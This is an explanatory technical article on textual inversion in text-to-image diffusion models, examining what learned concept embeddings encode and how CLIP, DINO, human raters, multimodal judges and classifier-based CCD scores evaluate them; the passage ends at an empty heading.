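# Whether learned text embeddings in diffusion models capture the concept they stand for

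## What a learned concept embedding is, and what it would mean for it to capture a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, and the prompt influences every step. Ordinary words work for many things, but they describe some things badly, such as one particular pet or an illustrator's unnamed style. Textual inversion addresses this by running an optimisation procedure on a few example pictures to find a vector (a list of numbers), called a concept embedding, that can take the place of a word in a prompt. The model itself stays frozen during this procedure.

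*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion to put users' own objects and styles into new pictures. Researchers have since used the vectors it learns for other purposes, such as steering a model away from unwanted content or helping to recognise things in real photographs. These uses depend on what the vector encodes, which the generated pictures alone do not show. Suppose textual inversion turns five photographs of an orange cat on the same grey sofa into one vector, and a model given "a photo of" plus that vector draws an orange cat. The vector may encode the cat alone, or both the cat and the sofa. It may also be a combination of numbers that makes this one model draw orange cats but otherwise has nothing in common with the words "orange cat".

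### From a prompt to a picture

Most work on concept embeddings uses latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The first component is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a small block of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder expands the latent into an image again. In version 1.4 of the widely used Stable Diffusion model, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image has, as Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows. Diffusion takes place entirely on latents, and the decoder produces pixels only at the end.

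The model processes the prompt separately. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 items, and pads the sequence to 77 positions. "Puppy", for example, is item 6829. A lookup table then gives each token its token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is the same in every prompt. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position, and the sum enters the text encoder, a transformer network whose layers mix information between positions. The encoder outputs 77 new vectors, also of 768 numbers each. These vectors depend on context, so the output for "orange" differs between "an orange cat" and "an orange in a bowl", although its token embedding is the same in both.

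Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on several hundred million captioned images. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Training pulled the vector for each image towards the vector for its caption and pushed it away from the vectors for other captions, so the cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector can serve as a score for how well the two match. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the group that developed the model, the CLIP variant is ViT-L/14 and the image generator receives the text encoder's "non-pooled" output, meaning the whole sequence of vectors rather than the single summary vector that CLIP uses for matching. A concept embedding has to pass through CLIP's text encoder, and many researchers also use CLIP to score the resulting pictures,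 so the generator and the scoring model may share some of their errors.

The text meets the image in a network called the UNet, which predicts the noise in a latent. Write z_t for a latent at noise level t, φ(z_t) for the UNet's intermediate description of it, with one row per image location, and c for the encoder's outputs. Learned matrices produce queries Q = W_Q φ(z_t) from the image, and keys K = W_K c and values V = W_V c from the text. A cross-attention layer then computes

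Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a query. For each image location, QKᵀ contains one match score per prompt position. The softmax converts the 77 scores into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. Since the weights sum to one, a larger share for one position leaves less for the rest. That becomes important once a trained vector has to work in the same prompt as ordinary words.

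Generation begins with a latent of pure random numbers. At each step the UNet predicts the noise, and a scheduler removes part of it; the notebook's examples use 30 or 50 steps, against 1,000 noise levels in training. Most users also apply classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. The UNet makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

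ε̂ = ε_empty + s · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

When s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. The notebook's first example sets s to 7.5, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. CompVis removed the text from 10 per cent of the examples when training the later version 1 checkpoints, to prepare the model for the empty prompt. If other text replaces the empty prompt, the formula moves the image away from that text's content. A concept embedding used in place of the empty prompt is called a negative embedding.

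### The textual inversion objective

The ordinary training of a diffusion model minimises the denoising loss, the mean squared error between the noise that the trainer added to an image and the noise that the model predicts. Textual inversion keeps this loss and changes only what may vary. It looks for

v∗ = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the UNet's prediction of it, and c(v) is the encoder's output for a prompt in which v fills one position. E is the average over example images, prompts, noise samples and noise levels. Gal and colleagues write S∗ for the placeholder that marks v's position in the prompt.

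One training step for the orange cat runs as follows. The program picks one of the five photographs and encodes it as a latent z. It picks a prompt at random from a list of neutral templates, such as "a photo of a S∗" or "a close-up photo of the S∗", and looks up the token embeddings for all the ordinary words. In the position of S∗ it puts the current v. The text encoder turns the sequence into c(v). The program then draws a noise level t and a noise sample ε and forms the noisy latent z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise. The UNet predicts the noise from z_t, t and c(v), and the program computes the squared error. Backpropagation carries the gradient of that error back through the UNet and through the text encoder to v. In its simplest form the update is

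v ← v − η ∇_v ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

with η the learning rate. Then the next step begins with another photograph, template and noise sample. Gal and colleagues started v at the token embedding of a rough one-word description, which for this example would be "cat", and ran 5,000 steps, about two hours on their two graphics processors. They recommend three to five images.

Only v changes during training, while the autoencoder, the UNet, the text encoder and the embeddings of all existing words stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, this means the optimiser adjusts 768 numbers. The Calvin notebook confirms this figure for version 1.4, and ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder*, a converted copy of the encoder from version 1.5, lists the same width and about 123 million frozen parameters in the encoder alone. Gal and colleagues ran their original experiments on an earlier latent diffusion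 model, which had about 1.4 billion parameters and its own text encoder instead of CLIP's. The settings that Rombach and colleagues give for that model put its embedding width at 1,280.

Freezing the model isolates the effect of the vector, because anything the model can do after textual inversion that it could not do before is due to those 768 numbers. *CONCEPTBED* (Patel, Gokhale and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods of this kind, compares textual inversion with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, which learn a new concept by changing the weights of the noise predictor. After such training, the altered weights carry much of what the model has learned about the cat, and inspecting the vector would not reveal it.

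### Before the encoder, or in place of its output

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, token embeddings and encoder outputs belong to different spaces, though they are easy to confuse because they have the same length. A token embedding is an entry in a lookup table and contains no context, while an encoder output is the result of twelve transformer layers processing the whole prompt. The cosine similarity between the two therefore has no useful interpretation.

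Textual inversion, as Gal and colleagues defined it, trains a token embedding v, which is an input to the text encoder. The encoder processes v as it would a word's embedding, so the output at S∗ can differ between "a photo of S∗" and "an oil painting of S∗ asleep". CLIP's text encoder is causal, meaning each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "a photo of S∗", the outputs for the start marker and "a photo of" are therefore the same for any v. Changing v can change the outputs at S∗ and at the 72 positions after it, nearly all of them padding, and the UNet attends to all 73.

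One could skip the encoder and optimise its output directly. The optimiser could then adjust 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and the result would not have to be something the encoder could produce. This would probably fit the five photographs better. But the result would replace a complete prompt rather than a word within one, so the encoder could not combine it with "asleep" or "oil painting". Results for one kind of vector therefore do not necessarily apply to the other.

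In one intermediate variant, which Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) describe and extend in *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, a small network generates a different embedding for each combination of cross-attention layer and noise level. These embeddings still pass through the text encoder, but the "word" now has many embeddings, so anyone who makes a claim about where it lies among ordinary words has to specify which one they mean.

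### Which concept?

Success means different things for different kinds of concept. If the five photographs are meant to teach the model one particular cat, the generated pictures should show that cat, with the white patch on its chest and the notch in its left ear. If the photographs are examples of a class, such as orange cats, the same notch in every generated picture is a fault, because members of the class vary and the pictures should too.

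A style, by contrast, must stay the same when the subject changes completely. Gal and colleagues train styles with the template "a painting in the style of S∗". If the example paintings all show cats, an embedding that puts a cat into a painting of a harbour has learned the subject as well as the style. Patel and colleagues also include attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, which always belong to an object.

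Researchers train embeddings for sensitive concepts, chiefly nudity and violence, to steer generation away from them or to test whether a model altered to forget them can still produce them. The CompVis model card warns that the training data contain adult material and lists depictions of extreme violence and gore among the misuses of the model. Violence is hard to capture in an embedding because, unlike a cat, it has no typical shape. It covers brawls, wounds and burning streets, it comes in degrees, and people disagree about where it starts. An embedding trained on a handful of bloody pictures might represent blood rather than violence in general.

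The photographs don't determine which concept the user has in mind. Five pictures of an orange cat on a grey sofa are equally good examples of this cat, of orange cats, of cats, of pets on furniture and of amateur indoor photography. Training provides no information about which one the user means, beyond the word "cat" used to initialize the embedding and whatever the templates imply. After 5,000 steps, the embedding may retain little of that initial word.

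### Five senses of "captures the concept"

The weakest claim is that pictures made from the embedding show the concept. For example, if S∗ stands for an orange cat, the prompt "a photo of S∗" produces a picture of that cat. This is called concept fidelity, and it may be all that matters to a user who only wants more pictures of the cat.

A stricter claim is that the embedding has concept-specific semantics, meaning that only the cat stays constant across the pictures it produces. A sofa in one picture means little, since every photograph of a cat has some background, but a grey sofa in eighty out of a hundred suggests that the embedding has learned the sofa as well. To try to prevent this, Gal and colleagues gave each training image its own second placeholder, S_i, and trained on prompts of the form "a photo of S∗ with S_i". They hoped that each S_i would capture the background of its image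 and S∗ the shared object. Burgess and colleagues use a related design for camera angles, with one token per scene and another that all scenes share. Neither design can help much if the same sofa is in all five training photographs, because then the sofa is shared content too.

Words can also be combined. Anyone who knows the individual words can understand "an orange cat wearing a red hat", "two orange cats" and "a bronze statue of an orange cat", and an embedding that functions as a word should combine with others just as easily. Prompt fidelity measures how well the picture also shows what the other words describe. Patel and colleagues sort these requirements into actions, attributes, counting and relations. An embedding could reduce prompt fidelity in at least two parts of the architecture. It could distort the text encoder's outputs for every word that follows it, and it could draw so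 much of the weight in cross-attention that the word "hat" gets almost none. But Stable Diffusion also has trouble with some prompts made only of ordinary words, such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", so a fair test compares the embedding with what ordinary words achieve in the same sentence.

In the fourth sense, v captures the concept if its meaning can be read from the vector itself. One test is whether the existing token embeddings closest to v are those of words like "cat", "orange", "ginger" or "kitten". Another is whether some combination of words, perhaps a weighted sum of their embeddings, reproduces what v does. If so, a person could check v for unwanted content without generating any images. How much a failure would prove is open to dispute. The encoder is non-linear, so a vector far from "cat" could still lead to encoder outputs much like those for "cat", and so to a picture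 of a cat. Distance from the right words shows that v is unlike ordinary word embeddings, but v could still capture the concept.

Last, an embedding that captures a concept should keep its meaning in a task other than generation, or in generation with another model. Someone who has learned what an orange cat is can both draw one and pick one out of a row of photographs. The version 1 checkpoints of Stable Diffusion share one frozen text encoder, so moving v from one to another changes only the UNet that receives the encoder's output. Moving v to a model with a separately trained encoder is a much harder test. The embedding width may differ, and even if it matches, the axes of two separately trained embedding tables have no common meaning, so the experimenter needs a translation between them. If such a transfer fails, the translation may be at fault.

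An embedding can have some of these properties without the others. Before the first update, v is a copy of the token embedding for "cat". It combines with other words as well as "cat" does, it exactly matches the embedding of a fitting word, it doesn't add a sofa to the image, and any model that can process "cat" can process it. But it doesn't represent the specific cat being learned. Training then moves v to gain concept fidelity, and no term in the objective preserves the other properties.

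### What a low loss and good pictures establish

A low denoising loss means that v helps the UNet predict the noise in the five photographs. The loss covers the whole latent, including the sofa. A vector that encodes both the cat and the sofa predicts the noise better than one that encodes only the cat, so past a certain point a lower loss may indicate worse learning. Other words play little part in the objective. The templates contain adjectives such as "clean", "dirty" and "weird", but the program attaches them at random, regardless of what the photograph shows, and none of the templates mentions a beach or a hat. The standard loss also doesn't depend on the distance between v and any existing word (Gal and colleagues tested a variant that penalizes this distance), or on any model except the one in use.

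Even for concept fidelity, the loss is an indirect guide. At low noise levels the cat is still visible in z_t, so the UNet can predict most of the noise with almost any prompt. The text matters most at high noise levels, when the subject of the picture is still undecided. Averaging the loss over all noise levels can therefore hide large differences between two vectors. Training also scores single predictions made without guidance, whereas generating a picture takes dozens of guided steps.

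Good pictures are better evidence because they come from the complete process, but they depend on both the vector and the model. The frozen UNet was trained on an enormous number of cat images, and its weights supply the whiskers, the paws and the lighting. The vector only has to steer generation towards this kind of animal and add what is distinctive about it. Many vectors might do that, since the objective may have more than one minimum, and later work on fracturing reports that embeddings for one concept can lie close to many unrelated words. A convincing orange cat therefore does not show which of these vectors the optimiser found, or how that vector would behave next to other words or in another model.

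The choice of pictures also affects what one can learn about the vector. For most of their illustrations, Gal and colleagues generated 16 candidates per prompt and chose the best by hand, though they also published unselected galleries and measured similarity to the training images and to the prompt. Such selection is common, and reasonable for someone who wants one good picture. It suits the study of the vector less well, because unwanted content shows up as a regularity across many pictures. An orange cat on a grey sofa is a good picture of an orange cat, and a viewer who has not seen the five training photographs has no reason to suspect that the vector has captured the sofa too.

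## Similarity scores and human ratings of generated images

Inspecting many images from every embedding takes time, so most papers on personalisation (teaching a generator a user's own subject or style) report scores computed automatically from the images. The simplest scores don't require a name for the concept. The experimenter generates images from "a photo of S∗", runs them and the reference photographs through a pretrained image encoder, and measures how close the resulting vectors are.

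### How the scores work

Let r_1 … r_n be the reference photographs, g_1 … g_m the generated images, and f an encoder whose output vectors all have length one. The usual score is the average cosine over all pairs:

S = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j f(r_i) · f(g_j)

Researchers call the result CLIP-I when f is CLIP's image encoder and the DINO score when f is DINO, a vision network trained on images without captions. CLIP-T measures prompt fidelity as the average cosine between CLIP's vectors for each image and for the prompt. All three have been standard since 2022, and *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) still reports them.

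A small example with invented numbers shows what such a cosine responds to. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers, standing for "cat", "white patch on the chest" and "grey sofa". (Real encoders produce several hundred, and none has so tidy a meaning.) The reference photograph gets (2, 1, 2). A picture of the same cat on a beach gets (2, 1, 0), and a picture of another cat, without the patch, on the same sofa gets (2, 0, 2). The cosines with the reference are

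same cat, on a beach: (4 + 1 + 0) / (3 · √5) ≈ 0.75

other cat, same sofa: (4 + 0 + 4) / (3 · √8) ≈ 0.94

The wrong cat gets the higher score, because the sofa takes up more of the reference vector than the patch does.

Other scores compare a whole set of real images (r) with a whole set of generated ones (g). The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets through an image classifier called Inception and describes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. The distance is ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½), and lower is better. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features but adds the average similarity within the real set to that within the generated set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. It works better than FID with small samples.

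Neither FID nor KID suits a concept defined by five photographs. Inception's features have 2,048 dimensions, and five pictures are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. Experimenters therefore compare the generated images with a larger set of related real images, but the score then no longer measures resemblance to the particular concept. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), which introduced Custom Diffusion, computed KID against 500 real images of a similar concept, partly to test whether learning one particular dog had damaged the model's ability to draw dogs in general. Textual inversion scored 22.27 (in thousandths), the same as the unmodified model. DreamBooth, which changes the weights, scored worse, at 32.53. This use of KID is a useful check on the model, but it gives no information about the embedding.

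### The original evaluation of textual inversion

Gal and colleagues used CLIP to score reconstruction and what they called editability. For reconstruction, they generated 64 images per concept from the prompt "A photo of S∗" and averaged the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of those images and of the training photographs. For editability, they wrote prompts that put the concept in a new setting ("A photo of S∗ on the moon"), changed the style ("An oil painting of S∗") or combined it with something else ("Elmo holding a S∗"). They generated 64 images for each prompt, averaged the images' CLIP vectors and compared the average with CLIP's vector for the prompt without the placeholder ("A photo of on the moon" for the first example).

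The prompt used for scoring leaves out the placeholder S∗, so an image of an empty moon can score very well. Gal and colleagues showed this by adding two extreme cases. One treats the training photographs as the output for every prompt, and the other uses images generated from the prompts without S∗. An embedding is interesting only if its images score well on similarity to both the training photographs and the prompt.

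They then varied the method. Some versions replaced the single vector with a sequence of two or three, or started with one and added a second after 2,000 steps and a third after 4,000. Another penalised the distance between v and the embedding of a coarse descriptor such as "cat", and another added a separate placeholder S_i for each training image. They also tried learning rates of 0.02 and 0.0001 instead of 0.005. For a human baseline, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at four images of a concept and described it well enough for an artist to recreate it. Each concept received five short captions of up to 12 words and five long ones of up to 30, which replaced S∗ in the prompts.

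By the CLIP score, images generated from a single learned vector resembled the training set about as closely as randomly chosen training photographs do. Versions with several vectors reconstructed the concept no better and followed prompts considerably worse. Gal and colleagues found that embeddings farther from those of ordinary words reproduced the object in more detail but followed the prompt less closely. The penalty and a low learning rate both kept embeddings near ordinary words, and changing the learning rate alone was enough to shift this trade-off. Human captions did poorly at both reproducing the object and following the prompt. Gal and colleagues suspect that a long description of the object draws the model's attention away from the rest of the sentence.

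A user study also supports the trade-off. Participants saw four training images and ranked the outputs of five models by similarity to them. In a separate questionnaire, they ranked outputs by how well they matched a text. Each questionnaire received 600 responses. The rankings cannot support the claim that the embedding reproduces an object as well as real photographs do, since ranking five models does not measure how good the best one is. Gal and colleagues themselves warned about this claim, because CLIP compares images by their general meaning and is less sensitive to shape.

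### Later comparisons

*DreamBooth* (2022) introduced the DINO score and applied it to 30 subjects, with 25 prompts per subject and four images per prompt. Real photographs of the same subject had an average DINO similarity of 0.774 to one another, while images from textual inversion on Stable Diffusion scored 0.569. Some of this gap comes from the prompts, which put the subject in snow or a jungle instead of asking for a plain photo. But people also noticed a difference. Asked which image better reproduced the identity of the reference item, 72 users chose DreamBooth's method in 68 per cent of 1,800 answers and textual inversion in 22 per cent. For prompt fidelity, the figures were 81 and 12 per cent.

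Two other groups ran the same two methods. The Custom Diffusion paper used ten subjects and 1,000 images for each. *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used 150 reference images, one per concept, and 1,350 prompts.

| Study | CLIP-I, textual inversion | CLIP-I, DreamBooth | CLIP-T, textual inversion | CLIP-T, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DreamBooth* | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.255 | 0.305 |
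| *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* | 0.827 | 0.776 | 0.670 | 0.781 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.726 | 0.753 | 0.302 | 0.323 |

The text scores in the middle row probably use CLIPScore, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so they are comparable only within that row. In all three studies, textual inversion follows prompts less well. Its likeness scores are higher in the Custom Diffusion paper and lower in the other two, possibly because the subjects, prompts and training settings differ. The Custom Diffusion paper attributes the high score to overfitting, meaning that the embedding reproduces the training images instead of the object in them. Its human raters showed no clear preference when asked which image better represented the object. They chose Custom Diffusion over textual inversion 51.6 per cent of the time (± 2.6 points), although textual inversion's CLIP-I was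 0.05 higher. On text alignment, they chose Custom Diffusion 72.6 per cent of the time.

The trade-off is weaker than the 2022 results suggested. *P+* (2023) trains a separate vector for each cross-attention layer and reports higher similarity to both subject and text than textual inversion, with a tenth of the training steps. Gal and colleagues had placed their additional vectors next to each other in the prompt, which made the results worse, so where the extra vectors enter the model appears to matter a great deal.

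*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) repeated the test on newer base models: SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.x, and SANA 1.5, whose text encoder is a language model instead of CLIP. It scored the subject with DINOv2 and the text with SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, using 160 images per subject. On SDXL, ordinary textual inversion scored 0.561 for the subject and 0.292 for the text. Shrinking the finished vector to the length of an average word embedding raised the text score to 0.466 but lowered the subject score to 0.243, an extreme form of the earlier trade-off. CrossInit, which starts training from the text encoder's own output, raised the text score almost as much, to 0.464, and kept the subject score at 0.545. The paper's own method, which fixes the vector's length throughout training, scored 0.450 for the subject and 0.522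 for the text. On both sizes of SANA, it stayed within 0.01 of textual inversion on the subject and gained more than 0.1 on the text, while CrossInit did not reliably keep its advantage.

The same paper also reports a survey of 100 people, who chose the fixed-length method most often for fidelity to both the subject and the text. On SDXL, the paper's main model, however, ordinary textual inversion had a clearly higher DINOv2 score for subject fidelity than the fixed-length method.

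### What else raises a similarity score

The captions CLIP learned from rarely mention details as small as a notch in a cat's left ear. *DreamBooth* points out that CLIP-I was not designed to distinguish between subjects with nearly the same description, such as two different yellow clocks. In an example from *EZIGen* (2024), plain Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompted with a detailed caption, received a higher CLIP-I score than a method that visibly kept the subject's details, while DINO correctly scored that method higher.

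But DINO can also miss errors. Peng and colleagues found that images with high DINO scores often had the right overall shape but the wrong texture or facial features. *EZIGen*, in contrast, reports that DINO scores are very sensitive to texture. Both observations rest largely on selected examples, so it remains unclear how much texture affects the scores.

According to *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026), CLIP-I and DINO scores often rise when the generated images share the references' background, palette, lighting, texture patterns, viewpoint or typical pose. In *NearID* (2026), Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues measured the effect of the background directly. They used image generators to replace the object in each photograph with a similar but different one, leaving the background unchanged. They then tested whether encoders gave the true object against another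 background a higher similarity score than the replacement against the original background. By their strict criterion, CLIP succeeded on 10 per cent of the samples, DINOv2 on 20 per cent and SigLIP2 on 31 per cent. When the replacement differed from the original object only in some of its parts, none of the three encoders succeeded on any sample.

If v encodes the grey sofa along with the cat, the images generated from "a photo of S∗" show the sofa too, and both CLIP-I and DINO scores are higher than for a vector that encodes only the cat. Like the denoising loss, these scores therefore wrongly favor a vector that encodes more than the concept.

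*BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) notes that a model that merely reproduces its training images will have high DINO and CLIP-I scores but a low CLIP-T score, and recommends reading the three together. This reveals copying only if the prompts ask for something new. A copied photograph of a sofa matches "S∗ on a beach" poorly, but it fits "a photo of S∗", so the scores for that prompt would not reveal the copying.

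### How far the scores agree with people

*ImagenHub* (2023) collected human ratings for several image generation tasks and correlated them with automatic scores. For pictures of a given subject, the correlations were all close to zero, at 0.17 for DINO, 0.12 for CLIP-I, and 0.09 for both LPIPS and DreamSim, two other measures of visual similarity. *VIEScore* (2023) used the same ratings but computed the correlation separately for each generation method, and found much higher values for some methods. The correlation between DINO and human ratings of consistency was 0.65 for textual inversion, 0.42 for DreamBooth, and 0.23 for a lighter version of DreamBooth that trains only small additions to the weights. For textual inversion, it fell to 0.08 when a picture combined two learned concepts.

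Peng and colleagues had seven trained annotators rate concept preservation from 0 to 4, with at least two ratings per image. For textual inversion, the ratings correlated with DINO scores at 0.50 and with CLIP-I scores at 0.55, while the correlation between annotators was 0.69. For IP-Adapter-Plus, a method that feeds features of the reference image directly into the generator, the DINO correlation was −0.04. Nearly all of that method's images closely resemble the reference, which probably leaves little difference for the score to measure. Similarity scores therefore seem to work moderately well for comparing textual inversion embeddings with each other, but they are a poor basis for comparing textual inversion with a different kind of method.

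The annotators also rated the textual inversion images poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averaged 0.32 for concept preservation, the lowest of seven methods, and 0.60 for following the prompt. The higher CLIP-I score for the same images, 0.73, means little without a reference point, because any two photographs of cats have a fairly high CLIP similarity. Textual inversion was at a disadvantage because it had only one training image, and a single photograph of a cat on a sofa doesn't show which of the two is the concept.

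Human ratings have weaknesses too, beyond the disagreement between annotators. Cvejic and colleagues trained a small network on top of SigLIP2 that passes their background test 99 per cent of the time, up from 31, but its correlation with the DreamBench++ ratings rose only from 0.516 to 0.545. The gain would probably be larger if background were the main reason scores and people differ. Perhaps the annotators also gave some credit for a familiar setting. Consistent with this, when Peng and colleagues told their automatic judge to ignore the background, its agreement with people fell slightly for six of the seven methods.

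### Multimodal models as judges

That automatic judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and images. Peng and colleagues gave it the annotators' scoring instructions, had it summarise the task, and then asked for a score from 0 to 4. On textual inversion images, its correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for concept preservation, barely above CLIP-I's 0.55. Its lead was larger for prompt fidelity, where its correlation was 0.49, close to the 0.51 between annotators and above CLIP-T's 0.37. Its advantage over the similarity scores was much greater for methods such as IP-Adapter-Plus, where it reached 0.41.

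A smaller model trained for the purpose can do as well or better. *RefVNLI* (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. For subject fidelity, it used pairs of video frames, with frames of the same dog as matches and frames of different dogs as mismatches, and added photographs in which a program had repainted the parts that identify the object. The model was tested on separating faithful from unfaithful images in DreamBench++, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For objects, the trained model scored 85.7, the GPT-4o judge 79.4, DINO 77.3 and CLIP 76.4. For animals, however, DINO scored 80.1 and the GPT-4o judge 74.5, so a large multimodal model is not always a better judge than cosine similarity.

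Judging relations between objects was even harder for models of that period. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), five models rated whether images from DALL-E 3 matched prompts about simple relations. Their ratings correlated with the average human rating at between 0.43 and 0.56, while the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.91.

Current models do better. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) broke the assessment of each image into yes-or-no questions and compared the models' answers to 5,924 of them with the majority answer of five annotators. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the majority on 85 per cent, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 80 per cent. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) reports, for 100 generated images, 98 per cent agreement on whether the image shows the right target and 94.5 per cent on whether the context is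 right. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier correlations because they include agreement by chance. If 95 of 100 images showed the right target, a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 95 times. The generators in *MDMR-Bench*, such as FLUX.2 and Nano Banana Pro, also take the reference pictures directly as input instead of using concept embeddings, so their typical errors may differ from those of a learned vector.

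Judges can also make the same errors as the scores they replace. Qwen3-VL-30B passed Cvejic and colleagues' background test on only half of the samples. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) uses each generated image as a search query and measures how high real photographs of the right identity rank in the results. For pictures of cars, the generator Emu2 scored higher than DreamBooth on CLIP-I (0.84 to 0.73), on DINO (0.75 to 0.42) and with the DreamBench++ judge (0.92 to 0.69). But when the search used an encoder specialised in cars, it found the right car more reliably from DreamBooth's pictures than from Emu2's (0.76 to 0.67).

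## Classifier tests for object classes

When the concept is a class with existing labelled photographs, such as beagles or ambulances, an image classifier can test the embedding more directly than a similarity score can. The experimenter trains an embedding on photographs of the class, generates images from "a photo of S∗", and runs them through a classifier that was trained on labelled photographs and was not used to train the embedding. This oracle classifier outputs a probability for every class it covers, and the experimenter checks the probability of the intended class.

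The test suits classes better than individuals. A classifier trained on beagles gives much the same output for any beagle, so it can't confirm that an embedding captures one particular dog.

### From accuracy to a difference in confidence

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of generated images for which the classifier gives the intended class the highest probability. It is coarse because each image counts only as right or wrong. An image with a beagle probability of 0.95 counts the same as one with 0.35, as long as beagle is the most probable class in both. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier is right about real photographs.

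Patel and colleagues address both problems with Concept Confidence Deviation (CCD). Write F(c | x) for the probability that the oracle assigns to class c for image x, and p̄ for the average of this probability over real photographs of the class. The deviation of a generated image x_i is

d_i = p̄ − F(c | x_i)

and CCD is the average of d_i over all generated images and all classes. A value near zero means that the oracle is as confident about the generated images as about the photographs.

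Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oracle's mean confidence on real photographs of beagles is 0.90, and that four generated images receive 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30. Their deviations are −0.05, 0, 0.10 and 0.60, so

CCD = (−0.05 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.1625

Accuracy for the same four images is either 75 or 100 per cent, depending on whether the classifier gives another class more than 0.30 for the last image. The CCD is more informative, but it is still an average. Nearly all of it comes from the last image, and four images at 0.7375 each would have produced the same value. Patel and colleagues therefore also report the share of images whose deviation is zero or less, which here is half.

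CCD can be negative, but that isn't necessarily a good result. Real photographs include beagles half hidden behind a fence or blurred by movement. A generator that always draws the whole dog, in profile and in good light, can produce images that are easier to classify than the photographs.

### The ConceptBed experiment

Patel and colleagues built their benchmark, ConceptBed, from 284 concepts: 80 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; 200 bird species from the CUB dataset; and four styles from the PACS dataset (art painting, cartoon, photo and sketch). They kept an ImageNet class only if at least ten captions in Visual Genome, a set of captioned photographs, had the object as their subject. For each of these classes, they selected up to 100 photographs in which the object filled at least 40 per cent of the picture. Textual inversion usually learns from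 far fewer and less varied images.

The study compared four learners: textual inversion on the original latent diffusion model, textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamBooth, and Custom Diffusion. Training all four on every concept took more than 1,100 runs in total. Each learner then generated 100 images per concept from plain prompts and three images for each of about 33,000 longer prompts, which came to roughly 500,000 images across the four learners.

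Each task had its own oracle. A small network, ResNet18, distinguished the four styles. Its test images came from prompts of the form "a photo of a [dog] in the style of S∗", with seven different subjects. A larger network, ConvNeXt, distinguished the 80 object classes. For the birds, a Concept Embedding Model predicted the species and attributes such as an orange wing. The last column of the table uses ConvNeXt again, but on images from the longer prompts, to measure whether the object is still recognisable when the prompt contains other content.

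| CCD (lower is better) | Styles | ImageNet objects | Bird species | Bird attributes | Objects in longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, latent diffusion | 0.0478 | 0.0955 | 0.2289 | 0.1174 | 0.1906 |
| Textual inversion, Stable Diffusion | 0.2456 | 0.0472 | 0.0859 | 0.0332 | 0.1090 |
| DreamBooth | 0.6825 | 0.0678 | 0.0963 | 0.0469 | 0.3527 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.6206 | 0.2085 | 0.3934 | 0.1743 | 0.4916 |

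Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion has the lowest CCD in every column except styles. For ImageNet objects, its accuracy was 84.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for real photographs, and 71 per cent of its images had a deviation of zero or less. Real photographs would also fall short of 100 per cent on the last measure, because some of them must be below their own average.

For styles, the older latent diffusion model did much better than Stable Diffusion. Patel and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's text encoder, which they think helps with objects but is less flexible for styles than the older model's encoder. But the average covers only four styles, so one difficult style can shift it a lot.

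The size of the deviation depends on the oracle. When Patel and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt with other networks, the CCD of textual inversion on Stable Diffusion ranged from −0.01 with ResNet18 to 0.06 with a large vision transformer. This learner remained the best of the four with every oracle, but DreamBooth and the older version of textual inversion swapped ranks with ResNet18. A CCD of 0.0472 is therefore useful for ranking learners under one oracle, but it isn't a fixed property of the embeddings.

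A trained oracle also covers only the classes in its training set. To avoid this limit, Patel and colleagues tried a few-shot classifier, which chooses among five classes after receiving five labelled examples of each. It gave 0.0489 for textual inversion on Stable Diffusion, close to the ConvNeXt value. *ConceptPrism* (2026) replaced the class-trained oracle with a judge model prompted to output 1 or 0 for whether a picture follows the visual details of the source images. This works for any concept, but a binary score loses the graded confidence that CCD was meant to add.

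### How well CCD matches human ratings

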